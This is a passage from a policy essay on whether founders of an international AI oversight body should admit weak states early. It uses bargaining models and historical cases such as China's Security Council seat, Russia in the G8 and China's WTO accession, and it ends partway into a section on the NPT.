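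The existence of a rival also raises the price of early admission. Suppose that a second organisation offers training and cheap computing power that make a weak state's outside option worth 0.10 if it stays weak. The value of waiting then becomes:

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.19

The state would refuse the 0.16 that it accepted before. Weak states therefore gain from competition between Washington and Beijing. The founders of the first body have a reason to act before its rival is established, but that rival, the World AI Cooperation Organization, has already begun to meet.

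The harm a rival organisation does depends on its rules. Two organisations with similar safety standards might duplicate some work and cause minor diplomatic friction. If one had much weaker standards, developers could move their training runs to its member states, and the stricter body would lose part of its effect. A founder deciding how much to offer a weak state to join should consider whether that state could host those training runs. A country with cheap electricity and room for data centres may be able to, even if it has no AI company of its own.

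### Can founders tell who will grow?

The 30% in the example is an assumption, and a good deal depends on it. With the other figures unchanged, the value of waiting is:

0.05 + 0.35 × the chance of growth

If a weak state has a 5% chance of becoming strong, waiting is worth about 0.07 to it, and founders who offered 0.16 would give more than twice what they needed to. If the chance is 50%, waiting is worth 0.225 and the state would turn the offer down. Founders can't make the offer to every weak state, because six shares of 0.16 would use up 96% of the benefits and roughly 160 UN members have no data centres suited to advanced AI. They therefore have to guess which states will become strong.

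ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, which suggests that a determined follower can stay close. But China was already strong, with the world's second-largest stock of computing power and many of its best engineers, so its progress offers little evidence about how a weak state such as Kenya could become strong. For the stability argument, the small gap is mainly a reason to settle China's place in oversight bodies soon.

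The gap also affects weak states through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies release many of the strongest ones, so their distance from the American frontier is a rough guide to how far behind a weak state would be if it relied on free models, which is at least about half a year. Free models make staying outside an oversight body more attractive for every weak state, even those that never train a model, and they weaken any threat to cut these states off from American systems. But running somebody else's model gives a state no ability to block others, and its access to newer versions depends on the developer continuing to release them. Weak states must therefore be offered slightly more to join, but excluding them is no more dangerous than before.

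Staying at the frontier has become more expensive, and Belfield expected the price of a leading training run to reach tens of billions of dollars. Brookings concluded in September 2026 that no middle power could match American or Chinese AI capabilities on its own. On this evidence, few weak states will grow into rivals of the leaders, and a 30% chance looks too high for almost all of them. A group of middle powers has better prospects, so founders might do better to negotiate with the group than with each member separately.

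Meanwhile, the computation needed to reach any given level of ability has been falling. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited a tenfold drop every two years. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in four years, about four times the computation used to train the Emirates' Falcon 40B. The rate may have changed since 2023, but if it continues, many countries could eventually train systems as capable as those that regulators now single out for extra scrutiny, even while falling further behind the newest models.

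The falling cost of building a dangerous AI model gives founders a reason to admit weak states that has little to do with bargaining strength. A state with a model several years old could not demand 40% of the benefits of AI, but it could still release something dangerous. As the cost falls, an inspection body will need access to more countries, and it would help to admit them before they can build such a model. Founders don't need to predict which ones will, because the falling cost affects them all.

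Such predictions can be badly wrong, as forecasts about nuclear weapons show. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By the end of 1975 there were probably seven, since China and India had tested nuclear devices and most outside experts believed Israel had weapons. Today there are nine.

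Kennedy expected between eleven and sixteen new nuclear powers by 1975, and three appeared. Founders who had used his forecast to decide what concessions to offer every likely candidate in return for restraint would have given most of them too much. Several countries with the necessary science and industry, such as Sweden, decided not to build a bomb. Kennedy could judge which countries were able to build one more easily than which would choose to, and AI forecasters have the same problem with governments that could afford a large national project but may never want one.

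However, Kennedy's forecast applied only if efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and American security guarantees gave many allies less reason to want their own weapons. The forecast may have been too high partly because governments acted on it. If so, an early agreement can affect which states grow strong, as well as what they receive as they do. The treaty's effect is hard to judge, because states that never wanted a bomb gave up little by joining, while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out.

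The difficulty of predicting which states will grow strong supports setting general rules early, because governments that don't know who will grow have more reason to agree on rules that are fair to both strong and weak states. But it weakens the case for making early concessions to particular states, since the founders would often choose the wrong ones. A body could avoid having to predict which states will grow by setting a threshold of strength above which any state gets a larger role. The founders would still have to agree on that threshold while they were uncertain, which is a better reason to negotiate early than a forecast about India.

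Governments also disagree about growth because some know more than others. In Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan and refused to make real concessions. Japan's leaders thought their chances were about even, and they knew more about the quality of their own army and Russian weaknesses in the region. They couldn't prove what they knew without revealing their plans, and Russia would have had no reason to take their word. Founders of an AI oversight body face a similar problem. As the LessWrong essay notes, outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, but they can't easily see which algorithms run inside it.

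An Indian negotiator asking for a council seat would have good reason to describe the country's prospects generously, and the founders would have good reason to discount his claims. If India put its chance of becoming strong at 50% and the founders put it at 10%, India would value waiting at 0.225 while the founders would expect to lose only 0.085 by waiting, so no fixed share would satisfy both.

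## Why start with a small group and admit others later?

Founders who cannot agree with India about its prospects could leave it out for now and reconsider in a few years. They might prefer to wait even if they could predict India's growth exactly, because a wide membership may reduce the agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires members to change what they would otherwise do.

### Letting the keenest states go first

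Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, explained why an organisation's founders might admit other states one after another, in order of how much cooperation each wants. The states that want the most agree on demanding rules among themselves, and the more reluctant ones join later.

A small example shows why the order of admission matters. Suppose that five states want to regulate AI to depths of 10, 9, 8, 4 and 3, and that there are no rules yet, which is a depth of 0. Each state prefers rules closer to its ideal depth and signs only if the agreed depth is at least as close to that ideal as 0 is. Every member must consent to the rules.

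If all five negotiate together, the state that wants a depth of 3 will refuse anything above 6, because 6 is as far from its ideal as 0 is. If the first three begin alone, they can settle on 8 and invite the others to accept it. The state that wants 4 is then indifferent, since 8 and 0 are both 4 away from its ideal, and the smallest inducement would bring it in. The state that wants 3 would be 5 away from its ideal if it joined and 3 away if it stayed out, so it joins only if membership brings a benefit worth at least 2, perhaps chips or training. Neither newcomer can later lower the depth without the founders' consent.

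| Arrangement | Members | Depth | Depth × members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five negotiate one rule | 5 | At most 6 | At most 30 |
| Three founders, nobody joins | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| The state wanting 4 joins | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| The state wanting 3 joins too, for a benefit worth 2 | 5 | 8 | 40 |

The last column roughly measures how much regulation results. Until someone joins, the three founders produce less regulation than all five could have agreed on. Starting small relies on others joining later, and a group that never grows may achieve less than a weaker agreement that everyone signed.

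The example ranks states by how much regulation they want, which has little to do with their strength in AI. Kenya has no frontier developers to resist a strict rule on training, so it might well want a depth of 9. The United States, whose government opposes global governance of AI, may want 3. Founders who followed this model would begin with willing states, including weak ones, and try to bring in the United States later. The model gives a reason to delay admitting a weak state only if that state is also reluctant, for example because it hopes loose rules will attract developers.

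### Different obligations for different members

The example assumes that every member accepts the same rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the conflict between broad membership and a deep agreement comes from this assumption and disappears when members can have different obligations. In the example, the founders could keep a depth of 8, ask for 8 from the state that wants 4, and ask for only 6 from the state that wants 3. All five could then join at the start without any extra benefit, and the total would be 38.

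In his own example, four states would each like to pollute at a level of 1, a fifth would like to pollute at 2, and each wants the others to pollute at 0. Without a treaty, total pollution is 6. One of the four proposes a treaty that sets a separate limit for each state and takes effect only if every invited state accepts.

| Treaty | Proposer | Each of the other three | Fifth state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
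| All five states | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |
| Without the fifth state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 3.47 |

The other invited states cut more when the group includes the state that wants to pollute most. That state's cuts leave them better off, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts and they will still sign.

Gilligan acknowledges that the result depends on a strong assumption, that there would be no treaty without the fifth state. That state signs only for this reason, since it would otherwise be better off outside, where it could benefit from the others' cuts and keep polluting. Real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state. He also accepts that some agreements require one policy for all. Countries that share a currency have a single money supply, for instance, and European governments did argue over whether a core group should go ahead with monetary union.

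Some AI rules could vary from member to member, such as contributions to a common budget or limits on computing capacity. A ban on training a dangerous kind of model would have to be the same for every member, because developers could otherwise move to the member with the lightest obligation. In Gilligan's example, a unit of pollution does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a strict member can partly make up for a lenient one, but no amount of caution in Canada would make up for a dangerous model released from a lenient country. Such bans therefore bring back the conflict between broad membership and deep commitments, though a country with no suitable data centres gives up little by accepting the strictest version.

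Separate terms also take more work to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement is wasteful because it offers every state the same terms, even though compliance is harder for some than for others. Tailored bilateral agreements avoid that waste but require much more negotiation. The 193 UN members would need 18,528 bilateral agreements to cover every pair. A single treaty can set different limits for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did, but governments still have to bargain over each limit.

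Research on existing agreements has not settled whether admitting more states makes an agreement shallower. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that this trade-off exists when a group of states first makes a trade agreement, because larger groups want more varied things, but they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. If AI bodies resemble trade blocs, founders have more reason to limit numbers at the first negotiation than afterwards. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, think this idea is too simple because depth has several dimensions. For example, an AI agreement might have very specific rules on reporting incidents but no inspections, and a state could object to one but not the other.

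### When narrow membership makes sense

The type of problem also affects how many members a body should have. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) offered three conjectures about membership. They called them conjectures because they had not derived them formally, though they drew on related formal work by others.

They expect membership to be narrower when enforcement is harder. If members can limit the benefits of cooperation to themselves, outsiders have a reason to meet the conditions of membership. A member that keeps breaking the rules also damages cooperation among the rest, who may have to stop cooperating with one another to punish it. This could happen with a weak state that means to comply but lacks the staff to supervise its data centres. In AI, however, members could often punish only the offender, for example by refusing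 to sell it chips while they keep trading with one another. Resuming dangerous training in retaliation, by contrast, would endanger everyone.

They also expect narrower membership when governments are unsure of one another's intentions. A demanding entry requirement then works as a signal, because a state that plans to break the rules is less likely to meet it. The World Trade Organization makes applicants change their domestic economic rules, and NATO makes them meet political and military conditions. By this standard, joining the current AI groupings reveals little about the intentions of a state such as Kazakhstan, which joined on both sides.

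Finally, Koremenos and colleagues expect membership to be wider when the main dispute is over who gets what. Two rivals dividing a benefit may each worry that the other will gain more, and that worry fades as more states join. More members also allow more trades, so a state that does badly against one partner can do better against another. A body that distributed computing power or the income from AI would therefore have reason to admit many states.

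Each of their conjectures describes the effect of one problem with everything else held constant, but an ambitious AI body could face all three. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, for example, needs enforcement, depends on what governments intend, and would affect who can buy chips. The first two problems favour a small group, while the third favours a large one. Founders could reduce this conflict by having a separate, wider organisation share out the benefits.

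### Speed

AI changes quickly, and international standard-setting is usually slow. Ho and colleagues think small groups of frontier states, or of like-minded states with relevant expertise, may have to deal with urgent risks first. They see more need for broad membership where consensus has to last. A small group's rules can also spread well beyond its members. Ho and colleagues note that many states follow the Financial Action Task Force's anti-money-laundering standards without being full members, because they think the standards serve their own interests.

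*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groups of standard-setters. The widest is the AI committee run by the standards organisations ISO and IEC, in which national delegations have equal votes.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed at Seoul | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
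| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they recommend using all three groups at once. The committee is also slow for reasons other than its size. It cannot set its own agenda, so it waits for proposals from members, and it typically revises standards every five years. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A standard revised every five years would fall behind even if only a few countries wrote it, and the committee is already free to revise its standards sooner.

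### Dangerous knowledge

Some information becomes more dangerous as more people hold it. Adan and colleagues expect AI safety institutes to hesitate before sharing the design details of the models they test, or techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, because a rival could use either to build stronger systems. They suggest that methods for testing national security risks might be shared only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have secure facilities. Wider sharing could also leave the institutes with less information, because companies may be less willing to submit their models voluntarily if they know the results will reach many governments.

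A body that distributed AI would have a more severe version of the same problem. Ho and colleagues worry that their proposed Frontier AI Collaborative could not give many countries powerful systems without also spreading dangerous ones. The most capable models are general-purpose, and it may be hard to stop someone from copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

These are good reasons to restrict certain information, but a body can do that without excluding a state. Adan and colleagues list things that institutes can share at very low risk, including how a country set up its institute, which models to test and for what, the software for running tests, and the definition of an AI incident. They recommend tiers of membership partly for this reason. A Kenyan official could help define an incident without learning how to get a model to write an attack on a power grid.

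Intelligence ties also do not separate strong states from weak ones. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance consists of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. If the network of institutes shared secret methods only with Five Eyes countries, only four of its ten initial members would qualify, and France and Japan would be excluded along with Kenya. Weak computer security is a better reason to withhold information from some poorer countries, because spies could steal secrets there that they could not steal from Washington. The members could test a state's security directly and help it improve.

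### Vetoes

Consensus becomes much harder to reach as a body grows. If every government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a given rule, a body of 10 would agree about 60% of the time and a body of 40 about 13%. All 193 UN members would agree about once in 20,000 attempts. Governments often follow their allies, so the real odds are probably better.

A larger membership also tends to produce a longer agenda. Koremenos and colleagues expect large and varied groups to link more issues, because members who care about different things can trade concessions. Environmental agreements, for example, often include development and technology aid for states that care less about the environment but whose cooperation the others need. But each extra issue takes more time to negotiate and gives some member another chance to hold up the agreement until it gets a concession. Governments put capacity-building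 ahead of safety in the consultations for the UN dialogue, so a safety rule in a universal body could have to wait for a deal on money.

Members could avoid vetoes by deciding by majority, which does little harm if the losing side is weak. In the five-state example, a simple majority would choose a depth of 8, and the state that wants 3 would refuse to sign unless it got something in return. Its absence would do little damage at first if it has no AI developers, but the rule may fail if it is the United States or China. Objections from strong states are therefore the greater danger, and keeping weak states out does not remove them.

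### So few can build it

Another reason to start small is that some agreements need only a few states. Gilligan's example is a treaty to clean up the Black Sea, which needs only the countries on its shores. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community as members. They were a small share of the world's countries but accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main chemicals concerned. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the UN panel's figures, so an agreement between them would cover more of its problem at the start than the Montreal Protocol did.

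That advantage would shrink as the cost of training falls, and the two founders would then have to bring in states that had no part in writing the rules. If their agreement also controlled the supply of chips, they would need the Netherlands and Taiwan from the start.

### Why late members may cost more

Ho and colleagues warn that clubs of like-minded countries make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later. The five-state example shows one reason. If the three founders chose a depth of 10 instead of 8, the state that wants 4 would need a benefit worth 2 to join, instead of almost nothing, and the state that wants 3 would need 4 instead of 2. Each extra unit of depth adds one unit to the benefit each later member would need.

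The founders may also lose interest in enlargement, so a government told to wait has reason to ask who will decide when it can join. Members with privileged access to chips or models would have to share it with newcomers, and under consensus any one member could refuse an applicant. Koremenos and colleagues observe that institutions rarely adjust at once when states gain or lose power. They write that Japan and Germany still play modest roles in the UN because neither has been able to reverse the 1944–45 decision to leave them off the Security Council.

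*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* uses a model of problems such as climate change to show that a coalition can start small and become large over time. It also finds that narrow, deep agreements tend to last longer than broad, shallow ones. But this kind of model does not include rival coalitions, which a state outside an AI body may be able to join.

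Suppose a rival organisation offers membership at a depth of 4. The state that wants 4 would get exactly what it wants there, so it would need a benefit worth 4 to join the founders at 8 instead. The state that wants 3 would be 1 away from its ideal in the rival and 5 away with the founders, so it would also need 4. The total benefit needed to bring in both states rises from 2 to 8. The World AI Cooperation Organization could become such a rival if it adopted loose safety rules, so founders who plan to admit reluctant states at some point have a reason to do so before those rules are in place.

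## What happened when earlier bodies admitted weak actors early?

Earlier international bodies sometimes gave a state a seat before it was strong enough to demand one. The best-documented examples are China's and France's permanent seats on the UN Security Council in 1945, Russia's entry to the G7 in the 1990s, and China's accession to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001.

These three cases can't show how often early admission works, because they are famous for newcomers that mattered later and leave out weak states that joined a body and stayed weak. The newcomers were also very large countries or former great powers, so the cases are more relevant to admitting India than Togo, and China appears twice. Any account of what would have happened if China had not received a seat in 1945 is partly a guess.

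### China and France on the Security Council

By late 1943, after six years of war, Japan occupied much of China, and a Communist army held another part against Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government. France had lost to Germany in six weeks in 1940 and had then let Japanese troops into its colony of Indochina.

At Tehran in November 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt proposed to Stalin that "Four Policemen" (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China, but not France) should act at once against any threat to peace after the war. Stalin doubted that China would be very powerful by then and thought that European states would resent its authority over them. According to the *Bohlen Minutes*, kept by the American interpreter Charles Bohlen, Roosevelt replied that he knew China was weak but was thinking further ahead. China had 400 million people, and he thought it "better to have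 them as friends rather than as a potential source of trouble".

This is the stability argument in its simplest form, but Roosevelt had other motives. Takahashi (2021), in *Making China a Great Power*, finds that in 1942 Roosevelt wanted China to form a unified central government before it became a policeman. He then dropped this condition because no other Asian country could do the job and he feared the accusation that the white races meant to dominate the world. He also told the British foreign secretary that China would side with the United States in any serious conflict with Russia. Takahashi concludes that Roosevelt saw China as a junior partner, to be guided until it was united and modern. The Allies treated China as a junior partner too, rarely consulting its government about the postwar order and never admitting it to the Anglo-American military staff.

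In May 1943 Churchill said China was "not comparable to the others", though he would accept it if Washington insisted, according to a British memorandum in *Third Washington Conference (TRIDENT)*. Finest Hour's *Wit and Wisdom* (2009) attributes his doubts to China's internal divisions and its performance against Japan. He cared more about rebuilding France. Roosevelt had told Stalin that America would send only planes and ships to a future European crisis, so Britain had good reason to want a second army in western Europe.

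The other two leaders had been much less generous to France. Roosevelt told the Soviet foreign minister in 1942 that France might be a great power again in 10 or 20 years. At Tehran, Stalin argued that France deserved no considerate treatment, according to Bohlen's *Tehran Conference* (1943). But the Allies soon needed French soldiers. In October 1944 Churchill told Stalin that he did not expect the Americans to stay long in occupied Germany, and Stalin suggested that France provide some of the forces, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow* (1944).

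The UN's founders drafted its terms at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in the autumn of 1944. The draft, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Dumbarton Oaks*, gave permanent Security Council seats to the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, China and, "in due course", France. Neither China nor France had to make reforms or pass a later review. Time magazine reported that the Chinese delegates, who arrived after the Russians had left, were there largely to approve what the other three had already agreed.

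China's seat also gave Churchill a reason to want a stronger veto. The Americans had proposed barring permanent members from voting on their own disputes. Churchill told Stalin he now saw the case against this, because if China asked for Hong Kong, Britain would have to leave the room while Russia and the United States settled the matter. The final Charter lets permanent members veto enforcement action even against themselves.

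Roosevelt tried to do the same for Brazil. Garcia, in *De como o Brasil quase se tornou membro permanente*, describes how close the country came. Britain and the Soviet Union refused, and the American delegation then proposed a clause that would have let other countries become permanent members later. Takahashi notes that this failed too, and the founders kept a fixed list of permanent members.

Roosevelt's plan for a friendly China lasted four years. The Communists won the civil war in 1949 and the Nationalists fled to Taiwan, but they kept China's seat and voted with Washington. The Soviet delegate boycotted the Council in protest from January 1950, so he was absent in June when the Council called on members to defend South Korea. That autumn Beijing sent its army into Korea, where it fought American troops serving under the UN flag.

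The dispute over China also divided the founders. The British Cabinet's *Cabinet conclusions on China's intervention in the Korean War* (1950) records that ministers asked whether it was time to discuss a long-term settlement with China, but feared losing American support in Europe. In opposition, Churchill had argued that governments opened diplomatic relations "not to confer a compliment, but to secure a convenience". But as prime minister in 1954 he judged the time "not appropriate" to bring Beijing into the UN, and the Labour politician Aneurin Bevan attacked him for it, according to Papers Past (1954).

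The General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing on 25 October 1971, by 76 votes to 35, over American opposition. It could do this because China already had a permanent seat, so members only had to decide which government spoke for the country. A new permanent seat would have needed an amendment to the Charter, which any permanent member can block.

Roosevelt's decision therefore won the loyalty of a government that ruled only Taiwan and nearby islands, but did not restrain the one that ruled the 400 million people on the mainland. He had foreseen how strong China would become but not who would govern it. A founder who admits a weak state deals with its current rulers, and a later government may not feel indebted to the founder.

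After taking over China's UN seat in 1971, Beijing used its veto sparingly, twice in 1972 and then not until 1997. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because China was also drawing closer to the United States for fear of the Soviet Union, which may explain the few vetoes. Both Chinese governments used the veto to keep other weak states out of the UN. Taipei blocked Mongolia in 1955, and Beijing blocked Bangladesh in 1972.

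France regained its strength about as fast as Roosevelt had predicted and tested a nuclear weapon in 1960. It sometimes opposed its allies. France and Britain vetoed an American draft resolution during the Suez crisis of 1956, and President Charles de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's military command in 1966. Both seats lasted longer than the reasons for granting them. West Germany joined NATO in 1955, which removed the need for France to police it, and France still has its Security Council veto.

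If China had not had a permanent seat, the Soviet Union would not have boycotted the Security Council over who filled it, and the Soviet delegate would probably have vetoed the call to defend South Korea. The Council would also have had no permanent member from Asia while Asian and African colonies were gaining independence. Pressure for an Asian seat would have grown, with India as a strong candidate, but the existing members could have resisted it for decades. Excluding Brazil, by contrast, seems to have done the founders little harm. Brazil joined the UN anyway and founded no rival body, though no great power offered it one to join.

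### Russia in the G8

The G7 brought together the leaders of large, rich democracies to discuss the world economy, and Russia in the 1990s was economically weak. Its economy had shrunk by around two-fifths since 1990 and was smaller than Canada's, the smallest in the group. It still had thousands of nuclear warheads and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

Russia's main advocates were President Bill Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. Berger and Tarullo (1997), in *Your Trip to Denver for the Summit of the Eight*, told Clinton that Yeltsin's larger role at that year's summit symbolised Russia's integration into "the community of democracies". The argument was political, and a convincing economic one would have been hard to make. Japan, which had a territorial dispute with Russia over the Kuril Islands, was among the more reluctant members.

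The seat was also connected to NATO enlargement, which Russia opposed. At a Budapest conference in December 1994, Yeltsin attacked the American approach in front of other heads of state. The National Security Archive (2021) blames the outburst partly on Clinton's attempt to expand NATO while also being Russia's partner. Clinton and Yeltsin discussed the coming summit over lunch at Helsinki in March 1997, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation from the March 21 Helsinki Summit Meetings* (1997). When they met in Paris two months later, NATO and the summit were on the same agenda, according to the White House's *Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997). Russia and NATO signed an agreement on their future relations that day. In July, a few weeks after the summit in Denver, NATO invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join.

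The timing suggests that the summit seat was partly compensation, though Yeltsin was in a poor position to refuse. He had told Clinton at Helsinki, "There is no other solution for today," according to IntelliNews' *Clinton promised Yeltsin Nato expansion "no threat", newly declassified documents show*.

Russia joined on loose terms because the G7 has no charter, votes or formal admission procedure. Russian leaders first came as guests, joined the political discussions from 1994 and took part in most of the 1997 Denver summit. *Exchange With Reporters Prior to Discussions With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1997), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, records that when Clinton was asked there whether the group would become a G8, he answered that Russia "is fully included". The name G8 came into use at the Birmingham summit in May 1998. The finance ministers of the seven continued to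 meet without Russia, which was prudent, because Russia defaulted on part of its debt three months after that summit.

Russia's seat in the G8 was clearly useful once, in 1999. Russia objected strongly when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo, but the G8's foreign ministers, including Russia's, still agreed on principles for ending the war, and the Security Council based its settlement on them. The other governments could have reached Russia through different channels, but the G8 gave them an existing forum.

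Yeltsin, whose reforms the seat was meant to support, resigned at the end of that year. His successor, Vladimir Putin, tightened control over the press and his opponents, while Russia remained a member and hosted the 2006 summit in St Petersburg. When Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, the other seven members condemned its conduct but kept it in the group. Having faced no penalties as a member, Russia had little reason to expect any.

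On 15 March 2014, three days before it annexed Crimea from Ukraine, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have declared the Crimean referendum invalid. On 24 March the other seven G8 members suspended Russia and moved their June summit from Sochi to Brussels. It still has its veto at the UN, however. Informal membership in the G8 was easier to give than a permanent seat on the Security Council, and much easier to take back.

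Russia's seat in the G8 brought some cooperation in the 1990s and no visible restraint afterwards. This fits Fearon's and Powell's models, because when Russia was suspended it lost only a place at an annual meeting, which mattered far less to Putin than Crimea did.

If the G7 had kept Russia as a guest instead of admitting it, Yeltsin would have had less to show at home for accepting NATO's enlargement, and relations might have soured sooner. The wars in Georgia and Ukraine would probably have happened anyway, because they arose from Russia's aims in neighbouring countries, which the G8 had no means of changing. Admission raised Russia's prestige but did little to make it stronger. The rise in oil prices after 1999 did more for its budget than membership did.

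### China in the World Trade Organization

China was poor when it joined the WTO in December 2001, with an income of about $1,000 per person. But it already had the world's sixth-largest economy, so it was weak only compared with what it later became. It had first applied to the WTO's predecessor in 1986, and Qin (2003), in *“WTO-Plus” Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System*, describes the accession as 15 years in the making.

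According to the China Research Center, existing members feared during the talks that China's state-owned companies would compete unfairly because its economy was not market-based. They also suspected that the central government was too weak to make its own ministries and local officials keep its promises.

Clinton argued that membership in the World Trade Organization would open China's markets and spread economic freedom there. American exporters supported him, while trade unions feared job losses and many members of his own party objected to China's human rights record. The House of Representatives voted 237 to 197 in May 2000 to give China permanent normal trading status once it joined. Congress had previously been able to reconsider the low tariffs on Chinese goods every year. In Beijing, reformers wanted outside commitments that would help them overcome resistance from state industry.

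The WTO gave China full membership, but on harder terms than most members face. Qin calls the extra duties "WTO-plus" obligations. They included yearly reviews of China's compliance for eight years and a twelve-year rule that let other members restrict sudden surges of Chinese imports.

The most disputed term was Article 15 of China's entry protocol, which deals with dumping, the practice of selling exports below their normal price. Suppose that a Chinese factory sells a bicycle for $95 at home and $100 abroad. Under the ordinary rule this is not dumping, because the export price is higher. Article 15 let the importing country ignore the Chinese price unless the producer could show that market conditions prevailed in its industry. Officials could then use the price in a comparable country instead. If the same bicycle sold for $140 there, the dumping margin would be:

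(140 − 100) / 100 = 40%

The importing country could put a 40% duty on a bicycle that was not dumped under the ordinary measure. Pan argues that such conditions discriminated against China, held back its trade and violated the WTO's principle of equal treatment.

Part of Article 15 of China's WTO accession protocol expired in December 2016, as RANE's *China's Unfinished Trade Revolution* (2016) explains. The protocol did not clearly state what would happen then. Beijing thought that other members now had to treat China as a market economy, but *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession* finds no such obligation in the text. China brought cases against the United States and the EU, but let the EU case lapse before the WTO had published a ruling.

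China's economy grew quickly after it joined the WTO. *Assessing the Impact of WTO Accession on China's Economic Growth* (Li, Liu and Zhou, 2023) gives the increase in inflation-adjusted income per person for three periods. The yearly rates are calculated from its figures.

| Period | Total growth | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32% | About 7% |
| 2002–2006 | 49% | About 10.5% |
| 2007–2011 | 43% | About 9.4% |

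It is unclear how much of the acceleration came from membership, because the Asian financial crisis held down growth in the first period and China's reforms of state industry in the late 1990s were starting to bring results. But secure access to foreign markets almost certainly helped exporters, and by 2009 China sold more goods abroad than any other country. In this case the founders did strengthen the newcomer, which is the danger Fearon saw in concessions to a rising state.

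Scholars and officials disagree about whether membership constrained China in return. The evidence for constraint is strongest where the rules were precise. China cut its tariffs as it had promised. In 2015 it abolished its export quotas on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, after the United States, the EU and Japan won a case against them. But such compliance has limits. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, citing national security, an area where WTO rules leave governments much more freedom.

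The rules were weakest on the role of the state, the question that had worried members most. VoxEU's *China and the WTO* points out that the protocol contains many promises to make an effort on privatisation and prices but very few binding commitments. Members had expected China to become a market economy. Their second doubt was that the central government was too weak, but the complaint today is that the Communist Party has tightened its control over state industry, which it plainly has the power to do.

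The US Trade Representative concluded in a 2017 report to Congress that the United States had erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO on terms that failed to secure an open, market-oriented economy. *China and the World Trade Organisation* (2019) puts more of the blame on the rules. The trading system had admitted socialist countries and big trading nations before, but never a country that was both. Its members had relied on a shared understanding of how governments behave in a market economy, and the paper proposes writing that understanding into the treaty.

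This diagnosis fits the evidence better, because China mostly changed what clear rules required it to change. But the remedy came late, because the WTO makes new rules by consensus, and after China joined in 2001 members could no longer tighten the rules without its agreement. Members had the most influence over the terms before China joined, and they used much of it on temporary safeguards against Chinese exports.

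One of the founders, the United States, also weakened the main means of holding China to the rules. It blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court until the court stopped working in December 2019, partly because American officials thought its judges had exceeded their powers. Since then, a government that loses a case can often avoid a final ruling by appealing, because the court has no judges to hear the appeal. How well the rules restrain a member depends partly on whether the founders keep the enforcement system working.

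China stayed in the WTO because membership served its trade rather than out of loyalty, and it still founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank when it wanted a larger role in international lending. Other members' hope that China would become a market economy has faded, but its seat is permanent in practice because the WTO has no procedure for expelling a member.

If WTO members had refused China in 2001, its economy would probably still have grown fast, since it was already growing at about 7% a year. Congress might have raised tariffs in some years, and foreign companies would have been more cautious about building factories there. China would have made separate deals with its trading partners, many of which wanted access to its market. Each member would then have had to challenge the rare-earth quotas on its own, without a common court. A longer delay might have produced clearer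 rules on state industry, but only if China had still wanted to join badly enough to accept them.

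## What happened when rising states were kept out or held to a lower rank?

WTO members never learned what China would have done if they had refused it. The founders of other bodies did exclude India, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain and China while they were rising, or offered them a lower rank, during the twentieth century or soon after it. These cases are no fairer a sample than the cases of early admission, because historians remember the states that resented their place and became powerful. Sweden and Canada could probably have built nuclear weapons but accepted a non-nuclear rank, and hardly anyone cites them as a lesson.

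### The cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (English text in East Germany's official gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff.

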